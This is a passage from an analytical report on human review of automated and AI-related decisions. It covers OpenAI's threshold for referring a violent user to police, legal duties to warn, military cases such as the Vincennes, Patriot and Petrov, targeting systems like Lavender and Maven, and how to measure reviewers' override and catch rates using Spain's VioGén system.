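The ban may have made detection harder. It stopped her from using one account, but it also meant the company could no longer see what she was doing, and it gave her reason to be more careful. Letting a dangerous person keep using a helpful chatbot so that staff can watch would be hard to defend. But a company that bans someone for planning violence should look hardest for a new account in the first few months after the ban.

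The reviewers' judgement was good if the lawsuits' account is correct, but one correct warning is weak evidence of skill, because people who favour many referrals will be right about some of them. Mint reports that staff went through about ten cases at a meeting in summer 2025 to settle the criteria, and that the investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the company did. In another case that employees debated, a Texas teenager had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and a photograph of himself holding a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't show the decision was right, because he could still be dangerous and a report might have got him help.

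The clearest failure is the threshold, which gave the company no way to tell the police about someone who seemed dangerous but not about to act. Nobody passed the case on, so there was no hand-over to judge.

### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, said in February that the attack "could have been prevented". That is reasonable, but the stronger claim that a lower threshold would have prevented it assumes that the police would have acted effectively and that the effect would have lasted eight months.

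The RCMP said after the attack that officers had already been to the family's home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. Mother Jones reported that she had also spent time in psychiatric hospitals. None of this prevented the attack, so another police visit might not have either.

But the police had not seen the chats. An officer who knew about the hospital stays and the guns could have read them very differently from an OpenAI employee who knew about neither. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that, according to the province's complaint, the company had her name, email address and approximate location, which could have helped the police connect the chats to what they knew about her. In the Southport case, too, the most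 worrying facts were spread across several agencies.

Suppose that the police had an 80% chance of identifying and visiting her, that a visit had a 50% chance of leading to treatment or the removal of guns, and that either measure had a 50% chance of still protecting people in February. The referral would then have had a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) of preventing the attack. These numbers are guesses, but even a much smaller chance of saving eight lives would justify a visit. However, a 20% chance is too low to tell the families that a referral from OpenAI would have prevented the attack.

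Much of the preparation may also have come later. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State for allegedly giving her advice and money in the six months before the attack. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, this help began after the June ban, and police who visited that month might have found no plan to disrupt. Police acting on a referral based on the second account, in November or December, would have had a better chance of finding one.

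### The case against reporting widely

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many who describe violence are writing fiction or trying to cope with a thought that frightens them. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that staff might pass conversations to the police, Al-Sibai found that many users were furious. If people stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to one that nobody monitors, the company loses the chance to detect a threat or refer someone for help.

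Geist (2026) makes the legal version of this argument in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. Canada's earlier online harms bill, which never became law, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, except child sexual abuse material. Its drafters added these limits after critics attacked a previous proposal for encouraging surveillance. Geist argues that a chat with an AI system is more like a private message than a public post, so a law that made companies look for dangerous users would undo that protection.

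His argument is strong against a duty to search but weaker against a duty to report what a company has already found. OpenAI's staff had read the June chats before anyone considered calling the police, and its privacy policy for Canada allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. However, a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully, so lawmakers who want a duty to report may also need a duty to search.

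A needless police visit can do serious harm. According to Mint, OpenAI cited the distress a visit could cause a young person and their family as a reason for caution. In a country where police carry guns, an unannounced visit to a suicidal teenager may end in the death it was meant to prevent. Some groups will also be harmed more than others if officers treat them as more dangerous.

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million and a wide rule picked out one in 10,000 each year, police forces would receive 50,000 referrals a year. They would have to set their own threshold, probably knowing less about the chats than the company did, and a report about a future attacker might wait behind thousands about people writing horror stories.

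These are good reasons not to report every violent conversation, but they don't justify the old threshold. With its experts and new criteria, OpenAI can at least distinguish someone who uploads plans of a real school from someone writing a novel, and a report can go to a unit that makes inquiries before visiting anyone.

### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar problem for 50 years. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist there that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

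In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The danger need not be imminent. Calling the police does not always fulfil the duty, since the psychologist in this case had already done so.

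The ruling is a weaker precedent for AI companies than it first appears. A therapist has met the patient and can ask questions and arrange treatment, and a court can judge the therapist's decision by the profession's standards. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even a therapist might therefore have had no duty to act on talk of shooting strangers in a mall.

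Canada's Supreme Court interpreted imminence more usefully in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), when it allowed a psychiatrist to disclose an accused man's confidential account of a plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of serious injury or death, and imminence. It took imminence to mean a sense of urgency, which can apply even if the harm might happen at some unspecified time in the future. A company that adopted this meaning could refer a user without having to predict when the harm would happen.

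Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues for a legal duty to report, comparing AI companies with health professionals and with banks, which must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorism. She argues that companies will tend not to act if they set their own threshold and face no penalty for missing a threat. But a bank that is penalized only for failing to report has an incentive to report too much, and AI companies under a similar duty could have the same incentive.

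Even a narrow duty may backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states with and without mandatory duties to warn, and estimated in 2014 that the duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Many other things affect a state's homicide rate, so one estimate can't settle the question, but it is a reason to measure the effects of a reporting law instead of assuming they are good.

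### The law in Canada

Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report the account in June 2025. Eby called for a national reporting threshold, saying companies "cannot be trusted" to set their own. The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would create a digital safety regulator and require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*. The law firm Osler expects the bill to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions, according to its analysis *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*

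A crisis protocol could include calling the police, but much depends on rules that nobody has written yet. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that critics complained about the bill's lack of detail and that Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said it fell short of what the province wanted. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting* reports that officials expect to take up to a year to pass the bill and another 18 months to set up the regulator. On that timetable, enforcement could begin around the end of 2028.

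The main pressure comes from the courts in California. British Columbia is seeking damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The government that brought the case has since lost an election. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that Sharma asked the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that he would continue the case. The province was still among the plaintiffs in early December.

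### A procedure for passing cases on

A company can replace its single threshold without waiting for a law. The table outlines one alternative, which has a separate rule for people who seem dangerous but do not seem about to act.

| What reviewers find | What the company does | Who can order it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent fiction or anger, with no sign of a real plan | Offers help if the user seems distressed | One reviewer | No fixed limit |
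| Credible signs of a wish to attack real people, with no sign of when | Reports to a police threat assessment unit and searches for other accounts | Either of two reviewers, subject to appeal | Two days |
| Credible signs of an attack within days | Makes an emergency call | Any reviewer, alone | One hour |

A company will report more harmless users if more people can each order a report. Suppose that each of 12 employees would wrongly want to report 5% of harmless users, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them could order a report, the company would report 46% of the harmless users they discussed (1 − 0.95¹²). With two reviewers, as in the earlier example, the figure is about 10%. The gap would be smaller if employees tended to make the same mistakes, but a company still shouldn't give each person in a meeting the power to order a report. Requiring everyone to agree would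 be worse, since one cautious executive could then block any report.

If a manager wants to stop a report that a reviewer has ordered, the case should go to an outside expert on violence, who decides within a day. Publicity staff should take no part. Lawyers can advise on what the company may disclose, but they are not trained to judge whether a teenager is dangerous. Giansante mentions talks between OpenAI and the Canadian government about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, and those experts could fill this role. Another stranger would then read the user's chats, but that loss of privacy is worth accepting for the few cases in dispute.

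Reviewers need the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and a record of any earlier bans. The police should receive the same material for the relevant period. The report should also list what the company doesn't know, such as whether the user has access to a gun, so that an officer knows what to check first.

Before reviewers discuss a case, the company should record each one's view. It should also record the evidence they had, who made the decision and which version of the criteria applied. With such a record, OpenAI and the plaintiffs would have much less to dispute about June 2025. But the record also contains a suspicion that a named person is planning murder, and such suspicions are usually wrong. Very few people should therefore have access to it, and the company should delete it after a fixed period unless the case is still open.

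Under these rules, the June 2025 account would probably have fallen in the middle row, so the RCMP would have received a report within two days and a reviewer would have been looking for the second account. That would still have achieved nothing if the report had sat in a general inbox, or if each agency had left the case to another, as happened in Southport. A company should therefore keep a case open until a named officer confirms that they have read the report and are responsible for what happens next.

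## Reviewing under time pressure in war and air defence

An air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether the object on its radar is an attacker, an airliner or an aircraft from its own side, whereas a police unit that receives a company's report about a user usually has days to investigate. A human check can still work within a minute, but only if the person has other information to compare the alarm with and can do so in time.

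### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles towards them. It also recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare what the consoles had shown with what the crew had reported. The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with distances in nautical miles.

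| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aircraft 47 miles away, just after take-off from an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator announced a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 4 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles. One officer called out that it might be an airliner |
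| 5 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, and warnings continued |
| 6 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending. The captain decided to fire |
| 7 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |

The military code did not come from the airliner but probably from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. The operator had aimed his equipment there and left it for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The report of a descent was also wrong; the petty officer's own console showed a steady climb. Doctors who advised the investigators thought he might have unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack he expected.

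Checking the aircraft's height would have taken seconds. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct figure on his console, but he relayed the report without checking the figure because he trusted the men who made the report. The captain's large screens did not display height. He had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and forty seconds when he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed.

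The crew also gave too much weight to the aircraft's silence. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the distress channel, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. If, for example, 95% of attackers and 80% of busy airline pilots would fail to reply, silence raises the odds of an attack by only about a fifth (0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19).

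According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people, so the crew had no correct verdict to overrule. Aegis recorded the right height and the airliner's real code, but military aircraft can use codes of that kind too. The crew misread or ignored correct data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) instead describe people rejecting a machine that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. A display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing would do more to prevent the crew's mistakes than teaching people to trust machines.

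The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether knowing the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more fact would have been decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true altitude. All three found that the captain had acted reasonably, but they were judging their own armed forces.

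The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, watched the same aircraft from about 18 miles away and judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him. But he had also noted its height and that it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals, and nobody had told him that it was diving.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and a person orders each launch. In automatic mode, it launches unless a person stops it. The army psychologist John Hawley, in a 2017 article published by the US think tank CNAS, calls Patriot one of the first American tactical systems able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

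During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which responded by bombing the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They launched a missile, as their rules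 allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

The crew's check was almost worthless. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the airmen had received no warning. Patriot's software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's query only repeated evidence behind the alarm. Working equipment could also have answered a second, unencrypted type of query, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's system. The crew also had little access to the wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

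The Tornado was descending towards its base, and the inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. But their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If the alarm had been real, they might have been killed while they waited.

Such mistakes were hard to avoid because real threats were rare compared with friendly flights. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft, meanwhile, made about 41,000 flights. The two wrongful shootdowns were only one for every 20,500 flights, but they were two of 11 engagements, or 18%, a figure the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives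 and calls unacceptable. The crew that shot down the Tornado had even more reason for doubt, since all nine real threats were ballistic missiles and their alarm was for a different kind of target.

The US Army's training taught Patriot operators to agree with the software rather than question it. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that critics blamed training based on rote drills, and that in some of the friendly fire incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed a wrong identification.

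The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, although it called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Such a system suited the Iraq war poorly, because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre of Oko, a satellite system for detecting nuclear attacks, on 26 September 1983. Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were tense. Petrov judged that the alarm was false. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, people credit his decision with preventing a nuclear attack on the United States and its allies.

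He had about 10 minutes, according to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs. He knew the system unusually well because he normally worked on its software. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the reasons he later offered. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he doubted the satellites, and ground-based radar had detected nothing unusual. The radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as time passed.

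Petrov's reasoning was good, but it could have failed, because an accidental launch or a limited strike might also have involved five missiles. He had no authority to launch a counterattack, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had told them the warning was real. His case is famous partly because he was right, but an officer who dismissed a true warning for similar reasons would have shown the same independence.

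Base rates supported him, though. If a warning system reports a false attack once every five years and a real surprise attack comes once every 500 years, the chance that a given warning is real is only about 1 in 100 before the officer checks anything. Because a mistaken counterattack could kill millions, the officer would need strong further evidence before treating the warning as real.

### What each of them could check

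| | Vincennes | Patriot battery and the Tornado | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent threat | F-14 diving towards the ship | Missile homing in on the radar | Five nuclear missiles |
| Source of the mistake | The crew | The software's broad criteria, together with the Tornado's failed equipment | The satellite system |
| Time to decide | 3 minutes 40 seconds, with less than a minute at the end | About 1 minute | About 10 minutes |
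| Useful evidence within reach | The true height, on several consoles | Very little | Ground radar and the small number of missiles |
| Effect of waiting | The aircraft would come within range to attack | The alarm would probably correct itself, but a real missile would hit | Radar would confirm or contradict the warning |

The airliner might still have been shot down if the crew had had more time, because the officer who could have corrected the report never looked down at his console. The operators who shot down the Tornado had almost no independent evidence to check, so greater care might not have saved it either. Petrov had both time and a second source of evidence. Someone deciding where to put a human check therefore needs to know what the reviewer will be able to see, as well as how much time the procedure allows.

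### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence policy act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

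Biden and Xi's commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would leave each country free to automate the warnings that lead to it. The American, British and French commitment is broader because it includes actions critical to informing the decision. But "critical" is open to interpretation, and a human can inform a leader by passing on a program's conclusion without checking it. The captain of the Vincennes had full control of the decision to fire, but he made it after receiving a false report.

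The promises are also hard to enforce. None of them lets outsiders inspect a nuclear command system, and a government can abandon a policy without telling anybody. Russia took part in neither the 2022 statement nor the agreement between Biden and Xi. An early version of an American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed from November 2023 left it out.

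A promise to keep a person involved still has some value, since it rules out a system that launches on its own. To preserve what helped Petrov, a government would also have to maintain at least two kinds of sensor that are unlikely to fail together, and require an officer to compare their readings before telling the leader that an attack is under way.

### Lavender and the length of a review

A missile crew has little time to decide because something seems to be coming towards it. Armed forces choosing targets to attack usually have more time, unless they put themselves under pressure by approving targets quickly. Much of the debate about this concerns the Lavender system, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza.

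In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described Lavender as software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The account said the military had checked a sample and found the software wrong about 10% of the time.

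The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict about the review, but less clearly about the software, because ranking people by their resemblance to known militants is a way of estimating threat even if the software that does it is called a database.

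Later reporting also disputes the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early claims of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had decided to accept. They say this in a footnote that relies on one *Washington Post* article from December 2024, which is enough to doubt the figure but not to refute it. Practices may also have varied between units and over time, with some officers making real checks and others not.

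The level of confidence the commanders chose matters even if every review was long. If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, the list included 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Confirming that the target is a man would remove few of them. A reviewer could identify many more by looking for separate evidence, such as an intercepted call, but only if the intelligence service had such evidence and commanders required her to find it before an attack.

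The number of names does not explain a 20-second review either. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each, which is about a year's work for seven people. An army can spare that many people, although it would have to accept attacking fewer targets in the first weeks of a war. If commanders insist on a faster pace, the shortage of time results from their decision, not from warfare itself.

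### The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The US Maven Smart System grew out of the drone-video project described earlier. It combines data from many sources, recognises objects in images, and helps staff identify targets and send them to commanders. A person can then approve or reject a strike, so Maven is meant only to inform that decision.

Its main attraction is speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite an earlier study of the army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a cell had to prepare 500 targets in a day and everybody worked for 12 hours, 2,000 people could spend 48 hours of combined work on each target, while 20 people could spend about 29 minutes. The software does much of the searching that once filled those hours, so the smaller cell doesn't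 necessarily check less carefully, but it has far fewer people who might notice an error, such as a building on the list that is now a clinic.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US command for the Middle East reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that it gave senior commanders information in minutes rather than hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. They cite a Bloomberg report from 5 March 2026, published before the strikes could be fully investigated. The report is good evidence that Maven made targeting faster, but not of how many targets were correct, how often officers rejected one, or how long they spent on each.

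A mistaken strike might not be Maven's fault. The intelligence might have been years out of date before anyone entered it, or an officer might have ignored a warning on the screen. Investigators could tell these explanations apart only if they had a record of what the system displayed and what the officer opened. In 1988, the Vincennes's tapes provided much of this kind of information, but they could not show what the captain had called up on his own console.

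### How West Point cadets responded to wrong advice

Researchers have rarely tested how soldiers respond when software is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. In their experiment, participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

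The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

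The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The last row uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and sex. By that measure, wrong advice still misled the cadets less often than it misled the public, but at about twice the 3.9% rate.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because they seem to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 rounds with advice, including those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The total in the table is almost exactly that. Cadets had also been right more often than the public during practice (77% against 52%), so they probably had less reason to switch. The similar percentages therefore do not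 show that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training in AI may explain why cadets resisted wrong advice. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also all attended one selective American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was said to have been extensively tested. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

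Conditions in the experiment were very different from those in a Patriot battery. Participants looked at still pictures, were in no danger, and always gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A crew that sees the software's label first may find it harder to disagree. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss a threat because the software has raised no alarm. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience of AI in between. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

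The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults. It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and those with the most were better at judging when to follow it. If learning about AI causes this pattern, a short course could lead officers to rely on AI too much. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, so armed forces should test whether their operators follow wrong advice before and after such courses.

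### When a check at this speed is real

A check is useful only if false alarms and real threats would look different to the person doing it. Flight 655's altitude could have helped, because it contradicted the report of a diving fighter. The friend-or-foe query could not help the Patriot crew, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would reply.

The person must also be able to finish the check before they must act. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds, needs 15 to understand an alarm and must give the order 10 seconds before the deadline. That leaves 35 seconds to check the alarm. If calling headquarters takes 50 seconds, the crew cannot finish the call in time for it to work as a safeguard. If three alarms arrive together, the crew has less than 12 seconds to check each one, even if it needs only 15 seconds to understand all three. An armed force should therefore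 measure how long its checks take when several alarms arrive at once.

The threshold for firing depends on who might be in the aircraft. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the captain of the Vincennes had that attack in mind. If failing to fire would lead to 37 deaths and firing on an airliner would kill 290 people, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 290 / (290 + 37), or 89%. For a two-seat military aircraft, the threshold would be 2 / (2 + 37), or 5%. This calculation assumes that an attack would succeed and counts every life equally, although a captain has a special duty to protect his crew. But it shows why a captain who cannot rule out an airliner needs much better evidence than one who can.

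When there is no time for a useful check, an armed force should treat the system as automatic, even if an operator presses the button. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises the same for systems that staff rely on heavily. The force can then judge the system by the criteria it uses and hold the people who set them responsible. The main American directive on autonomous weapons is compatible with this approach.

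### Deciding before the alarm

People who have weeks to think can make some of the decisions an operator would otherwise have to make in a minute. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many weapons from around the world and should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would probably have prevented the Tornado from being shot down. But they might also miss a weapon nobody knew Iraq had, so commanders need to review them whenever the intelligence changes.

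They can also reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look like threats. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command wanted every crew to test its friend-or-foe equipment with a controller after take-off. Such a test might have revealed the Tornado's fault while the aircraft was still far from the battery. However, an enemy who learns where the corridors are can fly through them.

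A commander can choose in advance when the software may fire without an order. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Aegis crews can switch on separate rules for identifying aircraft, suggesting targets and firing automatically. An armed force might allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles, which carry nobody, but require an order against anything that could be carrying people. This rule depends on correct classification, which failed in the second Patriot shootdown. The Defense Science Board records that one of the aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile, so the force would still need to test how often the software confuses aircraft with ballistic missiles.

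The rules for firing can depend on a battery's communications. A battery that has lost contact with headquarters, or has not loaded the current friend-or-foe codes, could automatically lose permission to fire at anything except a ballistic missile. This would have protected the Tornado but left the battery's crew exposed to a real anti-radiation missile. The crew could reduce that danger by switching off their radar, but then they could not defend the troops around them.

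Crews can rehearse who checks what. After the Vincennes disaster, Admiral Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm or reject any report that changed the crew's assessment of a target just before firing, such as a report that an aircraft was descending. He also wanted the main display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Both changes add only seconds to a decision during an attack. A crew could also give one person the sole task of looking for evidence that the target is harmless, so that someone checks and answers a call of "possible airliner" instead of just raising a hand to acknowledge it.

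For planned strikes, commanders can set the pace as well as the criteria. They can limit how many targets each reviewer handles in a day, require a recent second source for every target, and automatically remove targets whose intelligence is too old. An enemy may escape while staff look for a second source, but if he poses no immediate danger, a commander can often accept that risk because staff may find him again, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong house.

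## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The most commonly quoted measure of whether a human check works is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. Careful reviewers and useless ones can have the same override rate, so a low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

Two hypothetical police units each review 1,000 cases with the same software, which is wrong in 50 of them. Both units accept 95% of its outputs.

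| | Northern unit | Southern unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Right outputs overridden | 5 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Cases right after review | 990 | 900 |

The software alone would have been right in 950 cases, so the northern reviewers removed most of its errors and the southern ones doubled them. (Each case here has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong one always makes it right.)

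Two measures show how the units differ. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, which is 90% in the north and zero in the south. The false override rate is the share of right outputs that they override, which is 0.5% in the north and 5.3% in the south. These are the reviewer's sensitivity and false positive rate for detecting the software's mistakes rather than threats. A manager needs both, because a reviewer who overrode everything would have a perfect catch rate. It also helps to count scores that are too low separately from scores that are too high, since missing one that is too low may lead to a death.

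The override rate limits the share of the software's errors that reviewers can have caught. If the software were wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and reviewers overrode it in only 50, they would have caught at most a quarter of its errors. Calculating this limit requires knowing how often the software is wrong.

### How VioGén rates a woman's risk

VioGén is the system Spanish police use to estimate whether a man who has attacked or threatened his partner or former partner will do so again. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how it worked before the latest reform.

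When a woman reported violence, an officer answered 35 questions about her case, such as whether the aggression had escalated in the past six months and whether she had told the man she wanted to leave. The software gave each answer a fixed weight and added them up. In an earlier version of the form, which its developers built and tested on 3,907 cases, a total of up to about 9 meant negligible risk, up to 22 low, up to 35 medium, up to 45 high, and higher totals extreme. The developers chose these cut-offs partly to miss few dangerous cases and partly to fit the protection that police had the resources to provide.

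The risk level determines what protection the woman gets and how soon officers reassess her. At extreme risk, she has police protection around the clock and is reassessed within 72 hours. At low risk, she mainly gets follow-up calls, and her next assessment could be 60 days away.

According to Eticas, officers could raise the risk level VioGén assigned but not lower it. Any catch rate for VioGén in those years would therefore measure only how often officers corrected levels that were too low.

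### Where the 95% comes from

Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*). The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Eticas also cites a 2014 work for it, and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, cites Eticas. All of these may rely on a single measurement made before the ministry revised the questionnaire in 2019.

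Eticas concludes from the 95% that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight, and Sanz Gallardo concludes that oversight becomes a formality. They may be right, but the northern unit would have produced the same number. Officers also fill in the form themselves, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger may have let that belief influence the answers, and then has little reason to change the result. But if the officer has misunderstood something, the score will reflect the mistake, and the officer is the person least likely to notice it.

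Eticas also cites a more worrying observation, that officers seemed to rely more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If they change fewer scores because they are busy, they are probably missing some errors they would otherwise have caught.

### The scores of women who were killed

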